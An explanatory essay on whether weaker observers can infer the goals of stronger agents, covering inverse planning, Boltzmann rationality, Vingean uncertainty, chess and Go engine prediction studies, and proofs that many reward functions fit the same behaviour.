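# Can weaker observers reliably infer the goals of stronger agents?

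## Inferring a goal from behaviour, and what makes an observer weaker

Goal inference means working out from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to achieve. People do this all day with little effort. If a man is patting his pockets in front of a locked door, he is probably looking for his keys. The task is harder when the observer is weaker than the agent, meaning that the agent plans better, knows more or sees more options. The observer may be a person, a team or a computer program. Patients are in this position with surgeons, and people who supervise AI systems increasingly are too. Can such an observer still infer the agent's goal, and how far should anyone trust the inference?

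A club player watching the chess engine Stockfish can know its goal without understanding its moves. Stockfish is stronger than any human even on old hardware, and version 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest machines. If it pushes a rook's pawn one square in a quiet position, the player may be unable to predict the move or explain its purpose. But the player still expects the engine to win, and knows that it plays to win because the rules define a win and the developers built the program to get one.

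The club player fails to predict the engine's moves but correctly predicts the result. This combination of doubt about a smarter agent's next action and confidence about the outcome is called Vingean uncertainty. The player also knows the engine's goal, but from the rulebook and the developers rather than from the moves. An onlooker without those sources has only the moves, and needs methods for inferring the goal from them.

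### Goals and reward functions

A goal is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that guides an agent's choices. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake. An intermediate aim (or instrumental goal) is something it pursues because it helps towards a final goal, as winning a bishop helps towards checkmate. One way to tell them apart in people is to keep asking why they want something. The philosopher Daniel Dennett points out in *True Believers* (1981) that naming a basic desire such as comfort or survival usually ends the questions, since nobody needs a further motive for wanting to be comfortable. If the answer is an intermediate aim, we can still ask why the person wants it.

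Formal work replaces the goal with a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number. For chess, the rule could give 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and a half for a draw. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a more general version, in which the number depends on the whole history so far. The agent tries to make its total reward as large as it can, with later rewards counting for less. A reward function can describe an agent's choices very well even if nothing inside the agent resembles a table of numbers.

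### Inverse planning

Planning runs from a goal to actions. Inverse planning runs the other way, from actions back to the goal that would best explain them, and it needs a model of how the agent plans. Its core is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought each goal was before seeing the agent act. P(actions | goal) is how likely the agent would be to act this way if it had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal, then scales the results so they add up to one.

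The hard part is P(actions | goal). An observer who assumed a perfect planner would have to rule out a goal for good the moment the agent took one wasted step towards it. The usual remedy is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that an agent picks better options more often, without always picking the best:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × Q(action, goal)) / Σ exp(β × Q(option, goal))

Q, the value of an action given the goal, is how good a position the action leads to, minus a penalty for taking it. The sum in the denominator runs over the agent's choice set, which is every option it had at that moment. β sets how strongly the agent favours better options. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best option nearly every time.

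Suppose a walker is heading for either a café or a library, and the observer thinks the two equally likely. At each corner the walker can turn left, towards the café, or right, towards the library. The turn towards the walker's goal is worth 2 more than the other turn. With β = 1, a café-goer turns left with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 88%, and a library-goer does so about 12% of the time. A left turn is therefore 7.4 times as likely if the walker wants the café, so seeing one raises the observer's belief in the café from 50% to 88%. A second left turn multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, raising that belief to 98%.

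Small changes in the assumptions change these figures considerably. If the walker is sloppier (β = 0.5), the first left turn raises the probability of the café to only 73%. If instead the observer knows that nine in ten people on this street go to the library, the probability of the café is 45% after one left turn and 86% after two. The observer saw only the two turns and supplied the values, the noise level, the starting odds and the list of options itself.

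In the machine-learning version, called inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The candidates are whole reward functions instead of two addresses in a town.

### How well the model fits people

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason in roughly this way. In the first of three experiments, 16 volunteers watched 99 short animations of a dot crossing a 17-by-9 grid. Three letters marked the possible goals, and a wall, sometimes with a gap, stood in the way. Each animation paused before the dot arrived, and the volunteers rated how likely each letter was to be its goal. A Boltzmann planner whose goal could occasionally change matched the average ratings with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation for a planner with one fixed goal was 0.82, because it treated every detour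 as noise.

A much cruder rule, which uses only the latest move and picks the letter the dot seems to be heading for, reached 0.96. Most of the animations were too easy to reveal a difference between the two. They differed in a small group of trials where the latest moves pointed equally towards A and B, but the dot had earlier gone round the wall instead of through the gap. Viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because a dot bound for B would have used the gap. The latest-move rule rated A and B about equally likely.

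The gap between the models was larger in the other two experiments. In one, 16 people saw a full path and then judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The changing-goal planner correlated with their judgments at 0.95 and the fixed-goal planner at 0.57. In the other, 23 people watched dots that sometimes made a detour on the way to a marked goal, then predicted the route from a new starting point. A planner that allowed for an intermediate stop correlated with their predictions at 0.96, while the fixed-goal planner did no better than chance. Viewers were more confident that there was a stop when the detour was long and when the dot passed through the same square from several starting points. Their caution was sensible, because any path can be explained perfectly by assuming enough stops along it.

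Even infants seem to do something similar. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017), Liu, Ullman and colleagues showed 80 ten-month-olds a cartoon character that jumped a low barrier to reach one companion but refused a medium one, and jumped a medium barrier to reach another companion but refused a high one. Two further versions of the experiment used ramps and gaps instead of barriers. The character then chose between the two companions when both were equally easy to reach. Infants looked longer, 27.0 seconds against 21.6 on average, when it went to the companion for whom it had made less effort. Researchers interpret longer looking as surprise, so the infants had apparently inferred the character's preference from how much effort it would make. Looking time is an indirect measure, and it shows only which of two goals the infants thought the character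 preferred.

None of these observers was weaker than the agent in any way that mattered. The viewers in the maze study saw the whole grid from above, with the dot's trail drawn in. The experimenters told them that the dots were intelligent aliens, that walls were solid and gaps passable, and, in the first two experiments, which places were likely goals. Baker and colleagues gave their models still more information: how costs grow with distance, how the agent picks its moves, and that its moves always work. The modelled agent also had no private knowledge, since it saw the same maze as the observers. Anyone who can trace a route through the maze can plan that task at least as well as the dot. Liu's infants are a partial exception because they could not have jumped the barriers themselves, but the agent's plan was a single jump in plain view.

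Another limit is that the correlations compare people's judgments with a model of those judgments, so they don't directly measure how often the viewers were right. Inverse planning is a good description of how people infer the goals of simple agents, but the correlations don't show whether it gives the right answer about an agent that outplays the observer.

### Three ways of being weaker

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), written when strong players could still beat any chess computer, gives three reasons an opponent might fail to predict the computer's moves. The opponent may be wrong about the computer's information or goals, the information and goals may not determine a single best move, or the opponent may be "not so good as the computer" at finding the best move. For inferring goals, it helps to sort an observer's handicaps by the part of the formula they distort.

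An observer that plans less deeply than the agent gets Q wrong because it looks fewer steps ahead or misjudges the positions it reaches. Suppose the left turn, which seems to lead away from the library, joins a footpath that gets there sooner. The footpath is on the observer's map, but the observer has not traced the route that far. The turn is evidence for the library, yet after seeing it the observer puts 88% on the café. The club player's trouble with the rook's pawn is also a planning failure, since chess has no hidden information and both sides know every legal move.

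An observer who doesn't know the agent's options will get the sum in the denominator wrong. If roadworks have closed the right-hand street, the walker had to turn left whatever the goal, and belief in the café should stay at 50%. An observer who has not noticed the roadworks still goes to 88%. Similarly, in the maze study, the dot's path around the wall was informative only to a viewer who knew it could have gone through the gap. Infants also appear to take an agent's options into account. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, describe an experiment by Gergely and others in which an adult switched on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, most infants who had seen her do this with her hands free used their foreheads too, but only a few did so if she had been holding a blanket around herself, and the rest used their hands. The infants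 interpreted the same action differently because the adult's options were different.

An observer with missing information lacks some of the facts that make one option better than another. The walker would much rather read than have coffee, but knows that the library shuts early on Wednesdays and goes for coffee instead. If the observer doesn't know this, it can correctly predict where the walker is going but wrongly conclude that the walker prefers coffee to reading.

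These handicaps overlap a little, since a closed street is both a fact and a missing option, but they call for different remedies. More thinking time or a faster computer can in principle make up for shallow planning, but neither will reveal a closing time that nobody has mentioned. An observer can also be weaker in one respect and stronger in another, as when a supervisor who could not do a specialist's work has read files that the specialist has not. All the handicaps leave the observer with a wrong, or misspecified, model of how the agent chooses. An observer who applies Bayes' rule with that model will draw confident but mistaken conclusions from accurate observations.

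### What "reliably" means

Reliability needs more than one test, because an inference can be good in one respect and poor in another. The simplest test is whether the observer ranks the right goal first. Another is calibration, or whether the observer's confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the goals to which an observer gives 88%, about 88% should turn out to be right. An observer can easily do well on one test and badly on the other. If half the walkers in a town want coffee, an observer who answers "fifty-fifty" every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which walkers want it. An observer who picks the right goal seven times in ten but always claims 98% confidence is useful for minor decisions, but too overconfident to rely on for important ones.

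The remaining test is transfer, meaning whether the attributed goal predicts behaviour in new situations. To make such a prediction with the same formula, the observer works out what the agent would do under each goal and weights each forecast by the current belief in that goal. After one left turn, with the café at 88%, the chance that the walker next turns towards the café is 79%. Suppose the walker then starts from the far side of town, where the café is to the right. An observer who has inferred the goal predicts a right turn, while one who has only noticed that this walker turns left predicts a left turn. A wrong goal can still pass the test if it predicts the same behaviour as the right one in every new situation observed. For example, if the café and the library share a front door, walks to that door can't show which of the two the walker wants, however many the observer sees.

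Ranking and calibration require that somebody already knows the right answer. For a chess engine the rules supply it, and in the maze study the experimenters drew each path with a destination in mind. For many agents nobody knows the right answer, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists. Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for the everyday practice of treating something as a rational agent, which means giving it the beliefs and desires it ought to have and predicting that it will act on them. The alternatives are the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which predicts from what a thing is designed to do. Treating a lectern as something that wants to stay where it is doesn't improve our predictions, but taking the intentional stance towards people and chess computers improves them enormously. On Dennett's view, beliefs and desires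 are simply whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes. His *Real Patterns* (1991) accepts an awkward consequence, which is that two interpreters could each predict a woman well for years and disagree about a momentous decision, with no deeper fact to settle which of them had identified her real beliefs. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher Dennett was arguing against, held that beliefs are structures in the head, in which case a good enough look inside could decide between the interpreters.

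*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives Dennett's worry some mathematical support. It assumes a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is far more than any real observer sees. Even then, every system has at least one interpretation as an agent with a goal and beliefs, though it may be trivial, and in general there are many. Much of this ambiguity arises because beliefs and goals can vary together. For example, a walker who turns left may want the café, or may want the library and believe that it is on the left.

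Observers therefore need a reason to prefer one interpretation over another, and the usual reason is simplicity. Orseau and colleagues built a program that watches an object move around a small grid and compares two kinds of description: the object is pursuing one of four coloured balloons, or it is following a fixed table of reactions. The goal was the better description for some paths, and the table was better for others. They make the same point informally about a network trained to play the board game Go. A mechanical account of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is four words. Dennett gives another reason to think that rival interpretations matter little in practice. A thermostat could just as easily control the water in a tank, so its "beliefs" could be about almost anything, whereas very few interpretations fit a creature with many senses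 and many ways of acting. By that argument, a versatile agent gives observers more evidence for choosing between interpretations than a simple one does, provided they can follow enough of what it is doing.

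## Predicting a stronger agent's moves and its results

There is a limit to how well a weaker observer can predict a stronger agent's moves. Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If a club player could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, they could play the same moves in a tournament and be at least as strong as Deep Blue. Club players are nowhere near that strong, so they can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves.

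The argument appears in *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with artificially boosted intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out everything such a character would think of, an author would have to be that intelligent already.

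Under this principle, an observer can still predict many of a stronger agent's moves, though not all of them. For example, any club player can foresee that Deep Blue will recapture a queen. The principle also applies only to observers who have to rely on their own judgement in the time available. One reader of the entry objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its calculations with pencil and paper. That is true in theory, but it would take impractically long, and anyone with a copy of the program could get the same moves faster by running it.

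It also fails in games simple enough to play perfectly. Most adults know how to avoid losing at noughts and crosses, so no program can outplay them, and a good program's moves don't surprise them.

### Why the result stays predictable

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines watching Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either player's next move, he would choose the best move he could find, so his guesses would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only his prediction of the result, which is that Kasparov will probably win.

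His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict where the car will end up without being able to predict any of the turns. He needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, knows the roads and plans well enough to get there, but he doesn't need to know the route or even where the journey starts.

One commenter on the essay objected that nobody can calculate the path of a pinball either, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another commenter pointed out that someone who knew the odds of every bounce could calculate that the ball would reach the bottom, but knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to work out that he wins.

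Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes this precise with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, the observer assigns a probability to every legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players. But a club player expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a decent chance against RandomBlue. In the extreme case, the observer has no idea what Deep Blue will do and gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, and it makes RandomBlue move completely at random, so any club player would easily beat it.

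The forecasts of the result can differ because the observer can't calculate where each move leads. The list of probabilities contains only what the observer could work out about individual moves. It leaves out the knowledge that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win and is good at it.

The observer should also react to a surprising move in opposite ways depending on the player. Suppose Deep Blue plays a move the observer gave a 1% chance. Deep Blue must have rated it above all the moves that looked better to the observer, so it has probably found an advantage the observer missed, and the observer should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably picked a bad move by chance, and the observer's prospects improve.

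In inverse planning terms, an observer surprised by a move from RandomBlue trusts its own estimates of Q, the value of each move, and attributes the move to noise. If the move came from Deep Blue, the observer concludes that its estimates were wrong. An observer who is unsure of the agent's goal could also explain the move by a different goal. A queen sacrifice by an unknown player could be a blunder, a deep combination or an attempt to lose, and the observer may not be able to tell which from the move alone.

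The best-known real surprise of this kind came in 2016, when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game shocked spectators, and the program went on to win, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) reports an estimated chance of about one in ten thousand that a human professional would play the move. The professional player Fan Hui later found in the program's records that AlphaGo's calculations had pointed to a different move only a few moves earlier. It settled on move 37 only after Lee had played move 36. So even a predictor exactly as strong as AlphaGo would have failed to predict the move if it had to commit to an answer a few moves in advance.

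The gap between people and programs can also narrow. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) reports that professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared.

### When the observer doesn't know the goal

All these examples assume that the observer already knows the goal. Yudkowsky says he can predict the result of the game because he knows that Kasparov is trying to win it. For an observer who doesn't know the goal, Arbital suggests looking for a compact description of what the agent's past actions have brought about, treating it as a candidate goal, and predicting similar results in future. Someone who had never heard of chess could notice that Deep Blue's games tend to end with the opposing king trapped, and expect the next game to end that way too.

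The method works best when the result stays the same while the actions and circumstances change. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a thermostat. The heating goes on and off unpredictably, depending on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the temperature stays at 20°C. The steady temperature is good evidence that something is controlling it, even if nobody can see how.

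But results can be ambiguous too. If a taxi driver's trips always end at the airport, "takes people to the airport" describes them compactly, but the driver may only want the fares, in which case reaching the airport is an intermediate aim. According to Arbital, observers may be surer of an agent's strategies than of its goals. If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. The method also needs a history of results, so it offers little help with an agent whose most important action will happen only once.

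### How often an amateur would guess the engine's move

By Vinge's principle, a weaker player must fail to predict some of a stronger player's moves, but the principle doesn't specify how many. The best available figures come from a study of the reverse question, how well chess engines predict people. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) took games from the free chess site Lichess, where the average rating was about 1525, and sorted them into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900. They used 10,000 games from each group, which left roughly 500,000 positions per group after they removed the opening moves and any moves made in a rush at the end. For each position, they compared the human's move with the moves various programs chose.

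Stockfish chose the same move as the human player 33% to 41% of the time, depending on how far ahead it searched and how strong the player was. The version that searched deepest did best, matching about 41% of moves by players rated 1900 and about 36% by players rated 1100. The strongest version of Leela, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's self-taught AlphaZero, reached 46%.

Stockfish and the human players in this study chose the same move about 33% to 41% of the time. A player who always guessed that Stockfish would choose the same move as them would therefore have been right at that rate, although nobody in the study was trying to predict an engine. That rate is far better than chance, since a typical position offers around thirty legal moves, but the guesses would still have been wrong more often than right.

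This inference has several weaknesses. The positions came from amateur games, and amateurs may find positions from engine games stranger. The players were choosing their own moves, often with only a few minutes for the whole game. They might predict an engine's moves better if they had more time or knew something about how engines play. The study also limited how far Stockfish could search, which made these versions weaker than the full program. That may not matter much, because the three versions that searched deepest matched human moves at almost the same rate despite differing considerably in strength.

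Strong engines also disagree with each other, so the misses can't all be put down to the human's weakness. The deepest version of Stockfish and the strongest version of Leela chose the same move in only 47% of positions. Even two versions of Stockfish that searched 11 and 15 moves deep (counting each side's moves separately) agreed only 69% of the time. Many positions have several good moves, and strong players can differ over which to choose. When one move was much better than the rest, engines and humans agreed more often.

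A weaker program can predict a strong one better than another strong one does. McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia by training a network like Leela's on human games. Maia doesn't search ahead, and picks the move that a player of a given rating would be most likely to make. The version trained on players rated 1900 agreed with the strongest Leela in 63% of positions, while Stockfish, another strong program, agreed with it in 47%. This may be partly because Maia and Leela have similar network designs, and partly because the most popular move among many amateurs is often better than the move of any one of them.

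Stronger players don't necessarily predict weaker ones well either, because prediction takes familiarity with how an agent chooses as well as skill at the game. Stockfish is a far better player than Maia, but Maia predicts human moves better, and its best versions matched more than 52% of them. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a later program, Allie, that matched 55.7%, against 51.6% for Maia on the same test. Even programs built to predict people miss more than four moves in ten.

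### Asking people directly

Hardly anyone seems to have shown people chess or Go positions and asked them to predict a superhuman engine's next move. The closest studies use simpler games, weaker agents or both. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), people watched part of one match between human players in an unfamiliar game and predicted the next move. The observers' predictions fitted the actual moves about as well as those of a simple model of a casual player.

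In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) asked 86 people, none of whom studied computer science, to predict the moves of a trained program. The program played a larger version of noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares, in which four in a row wins. Participants watched it play three games and then predicted four of its moves. Ten people got the first move right, three the second and three the third. About 90% got the fourth right, because the program could win immediately. Within a single game, predictability can jump from close to chance to almost perfect once there is an obvious best move.

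Counting only exact matches understates how well the participants predicted the program's moves. For the second move, 62% of them chose the same wrong square, which was one of the program's own top four choices. The program was also not an expert player. The researchers had produced several agents by a process that introduced some randomness, and a few participants suspected that the one they were watching was playing at random.

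*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested predictions of a much narrower choice. A program trained on 30,000 games controlled a tank and had to attack one of four targets, gaining points for damaging enemies and losing them for damaging friends. The 124 participants predicted 14 of its decisions and saw the right answer after each prediction. On four decisions, at least 75% of participants without extra help were right. Every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing on some others, for example when the program attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind. Participants did not improve with practice.

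The researchers showed some participants which parts of the scene most affected the program's estimates, the points it expected from each option, or both. Afterwards, people who had seen both displays gave significantly better descriptions of how the program made decisions than people who had seen neither. But on three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays was the worst of the four at predicting the program's choice, and the group with neither was the best. Some people said they had too much information to weigh. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the program was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the display of expected points. That display seems to have helped people identify the goal, but knowing the goal did not reliably help them predict the next action.

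### Recognising strength and predicting success

Predicting a result requires some idea of how capable the agent is. Chess players seem able to judge this without being able to predict the moves. In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) asked 24 players, with an average rating equivalent to 1564 on Lichess, to tell human opponents from machines. Each played eight fast games, two against each of four opponents: a human rated 1136, a version of Maia that imitates players of about that level, Stockfish at full strength, and Stockfish reduced to level 4 out of 20. The experimenter took ten seconds over every move so that speed would not reveal which opponent was playing.

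The players took full-strength Stockfish for an engine in 36 of 48 games. They took Maia for a human in 33 of 48, almost as often as they did the real human (34). The weakened Stockfish fell in between, taken for an engine 30 times. Players also rated full-strength Stockfish the strongest opponent and nearly always lost to it.

Eisma and colleagues acknowledge that the players' opponents differed greatly in strength, so players may have judged an opponent to be a machine mainly because it beat them easily. The study therefore can't show whether they recognised an engine's style. It does suggest that ordinary players can recognise superior strength from a game or two, which is one of the things Yudkowsky's forecast about Kasparov requires.

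The weakened Stockfish behaved a little like RandomBlue, since it occasionally played a move it rated below its best. Players used words such as "strange" and "weird" more often in games against it than against any other opponent, including full-strength Stockfish. Some players took a mistake as a sign that their opponent was human, while others took it as a sign of a machine playing at a low level.

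In another experiment, people predicted results and still did badly. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) had 119 students play 30 rounds of a video game in which the player must land a spaceship between two flags on the Moon. On average, only 10.5% of their attempts succeeded, and most students never landed successfully. They then watched the first half to three-quarters of 20 attempts by a trained AI and 20 by a human, and predicted whether each would succeed, earning money for correct answers.

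The students predicted the human's landings better than the AI's. When they knew who was flying, they correctly predicted 70% of the human's successful landings and 66% of the failed ones, compared with 62% and 54% for the AI. The gap was similar when they did not know who was flying, so it probably came from the way the AI flew. Human pilots usually tried to steady the ship above the pad and then descend. The AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground to the middle.

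The students did not notice the difference and estimated that they had done equally well on both pilots. Those who were better at landing the ship themselves were no better at predicting either pilot, but were more confident. Overall accuracy on the AI's landings works out to a little over 58%. Since 60% of those landings succeeded, always answering "success" would have been slightly more accurate.

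The students knew the goal exactly and still could not predict the outcome. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that results are easier to predict than actions, but knowing the goal makes the result predictable only if the agent usually achieves it. Yudkowsky could predict a win for Kasparov because Kasparov could be relied on to win. The students were not watching such a reliable agent. The AI was normally much better at the game than they were, but Kandul and colleagues selected the clips so that the AI and the human succeeded equally often, which removed any difference in strength and left only the difference in style. If an agent often fails, an observer has to judge from its actions whether this attempt is going well, and an unfamiliar style makes that harder.

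### Strong agents that weaker partners can follow

Designers can make agents easier to predict. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018), 200 people saw the first part of an agent's plan and predicted the rest. They made the fewest errors when the planner had chosen a plan that would be easy to predict from exactly that much of it.

Chess is a harder test because the moves also have to be good. Players often copy an engine's recommended move and then don't know how to continue. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built engines that avoid this problem when playing with a weaker partner. The researchers call a strong agent's moves interpretable if a weaker agent can follow them up effectively, whether or not anyone can explain them.

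The engines played in two kinds of team game. In the first, each side had a strong player and a weak one who could not consult each other, and a coin toss before every move decided which of them would make it. In the second, called hand and brain, the strong player named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player chose the move. The weak player on both teams was a version of Maia that imitates people rated about 1100, and the opposing team's strong player was Leela.

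Hamade and colleagues tried three designs for the strong player:

- The first used Maia's own judgement to search ahead, so it planned for the moves that a weak player would make.
- The second looked two moves ahead, considered every possible result of the coin tosses, and used a strong engine to judge the resulting positions.
- The third was Leela with additional training in the team games.

All three beat Leela's team in both games. The second design did best in the coin-toss game, with 66.5% of the points, and the first did best at hand and brain, with about 60%. But Leela easily beat all three in ordinary chess, where the first design scored 0.5%, the second 14% and the third 12.5%. Playing moves that a weak partner can follow is therefore a different skill from playing the strongest moves, and these engines lost some strength in gaining it.

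All three won partly by helping their partners and partly by setting traps for the weak player on the other team. The effect of the traps was large for the second design. A good model of what a weaker player will overlook is useful for both helping a partner and trapping an opponent.

The benefits also depended on knowing the partner. The second design still won with most of 23 models that imitated individual people, but by a smaller margin, with a median score of 53.3%. The third did not work with a weak version of Stockfish, whose mistakes were unlike Maia's. All the weak partners in these experiments were programs, so it is uncertain how much the engines would help real people.

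### What failed predictions imply about the goal

The club player facing Stockfish knows its goal but can't predict its moves. It is also possible to predict moves without knowing the goal. Maia predicts about half of amateurs' moves because it has learned which moves people tend to play, and it wouldn't need any information about what they were trying to achieve.

Poor prediction matters more when the observer has to infer the goal from the moves. But an observer can still learn from a move it didn't expect. As with the walker's turns, how much it learns depends on how much likelier the move is under one goal than under another. Suppose an observer thinks an engine is equally likely to be playing for a win or for a draw. The engine makes a pawn move to which the observer gives a 2% chance if the engine wants to win and 0.5% if it wants to draw. The observer would not have predicted the move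 in either case, but seeing it raises the probability that the engine wants to win from 50% to 80%.

An observer that had given every legal move a 5% chance under both goals would learn nothing from the same move. Most observers will be somewhere in between, with a faint sense that a move fits one goal better than another, but such weak evidence can add up. If each of ten moves is one and a half times as likely under one goal as under the other, and each is independent evidence, the observer ends up 98% sure. But if it consistently misjudges what the moves are for, it will become just as sure of the wrong goal.

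## Errors from a wrong model of how the agent chooses

An observer can get an agent's goal wrong even if it understands every move, because several goals can always explain the same behaviour. A weaker observer may also misjudge the moves, and can then reject the right goal with great confidence.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If every number in a reward function doubles, the agent still ranks its options the same way, so the observer doesn't need to know which version is right. Some of it disappears with more observation. If the walker who used the shared front door later visits a town where the café and the library have separate doors, the observer can see which one the walker chooses.

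Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a kind of error that no amount of observation can remove. They imagine a program that can already predict what a person would do in every possible situation. To infer the person's goals, the program must still split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits the behaviour given a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

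For a walker who turns left towards the café, their argument allows some very strange explanations:

- The walker wants nothing, and turns left because it always does.
- The walker wants only to make exactly the turns it makes.
- The walker hates making those turns, and always does what it hates most.

Another explanation reverses both parts of the sensible one, the agent's goal and how it chooses. Stockfish's goal might be to win, with moves chosen well, or it might be to lose, with Stockfish always choosing the move that serves that goal worst. Both explanations predict the same games. In the formula for Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an option depends on β times its value, so reversing the sign of β and of all the values changes nothing. Observers normally assume that β is positive, but they can't check this from behaviour alone.

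Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Two minus signs barely lengthen a program, so "wants to lose and always fails" is about as simple as "wants to win and succeeds". The strange explanations of the walker are also close to the shortest possible, since each is little more than a copy of the behaviour. An explanation that people would find sensible probably needs more detail, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point informally and call it a conjecture. Their other results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could always invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol.

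One proposal is to measure simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this still allows strange explanations. Another is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three explanations of the walker but allow others like them. The double reversal would pass either test, since reversing both the planner and the reward function barely changes the length or running time of either.

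### What knowledge of the design adds

Armstrong and Mindermann think it may still be possible to infer goals. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. They must therefore share some assumptions, not learned from observation, about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they hope that with a few of them, the rest could be inferred from the data.

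Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player who holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely given the cards, but her opponent Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. These goals are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If the agent is a program, its design can supply some of the assumptions about how it chooses that an observer needs to tell such goals apart.

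Now suppose that Alice is a program and we can read her code. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. We can tell from the code which version Alice is, but we couldn't tell from her call alone.

Anyone can read Stockfish's public code and learn that the program looks for the move with the best score (the sign of β), that checkmating the opponent scores highest (the goal), and which moves the program considers (the choice set). But the reader still won't know how good a particular move is, because understanding a search procedure is much easier than carrying it out on millions of positions.

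Reading the code also works only if its labels are accurate. A variable named "chance of winning" could hold some other quantity. Brains have no labels, nor do the numbers inside a trained neural network.

### The queen sacrifice

Suppose an observer has settled all of this except the goal. It assumes that the engine chooses well, with β = 5, and that it wants either to win or to lose. The observer is 99% sure that it wants to win. The engine then sacrifices its queen. The observer thinks that this gives the engine a 10% chance of winning, and that the obvious alternative would have given it 70%. (To keep things simple, there are no draws and no other moves.)

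For an engine that wants to win, the value of a move is its chance of winning. For one that wants to lose, it is the chance of losing. The formula then gives:

P(sacrifice | wants to win) = exp(5 × 0.1) / [exp(5 × 0.1) + exp(5 × 0.7)] ≈ 4.7%

P(sacrifice | wants to lose) = exp(5 × 0.9) / [exp(5 × 0.9) + exp(5 × 0.3)] ≈ 95.3%

To the observer, the sacrifice looks about 20 times more likely if the engine wants to lose than if it wants to win. The observer's odds that it wants to win fall from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. After a second move like this, the probability is 20%.

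The sacrifice actually wins 95% of the time, not 10%. With the correct figure, the move is 3.5 times more likely if the engine wants to win, and the observer's belief that it does should have risen to 99.7%. The observer's only mistake was to underestimate the sacrifice's chance of winning, which made good evidence for the right goal look like strong evidence for the wrong one.

Raising β to credit the engine with more skill doesn't help. With β = 10, a single sacrifice cuts the observer's belief to 20%. The observer still relies on its own opinion of which move is best, so the more reliable it thinks the engine is, the more an apparent blunder lowers this belief. Lowering β only slows the mistake. With β = 1, the observer's belief falls below 50% after eight sacrifices.

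### Deferring to the engine, and what it costs

The remedy is for the observer to trust the engine's judgement over its own, as it would with a surprising move from Deep Blue. An observer that defers completely has no opinion about whether the sacrifice helps the engine win or lose, and assumes only that the move serves the engine's goal, whichever that is. The sacrifice is then equally likely under both goals, so the observer's belief stays at 99%.

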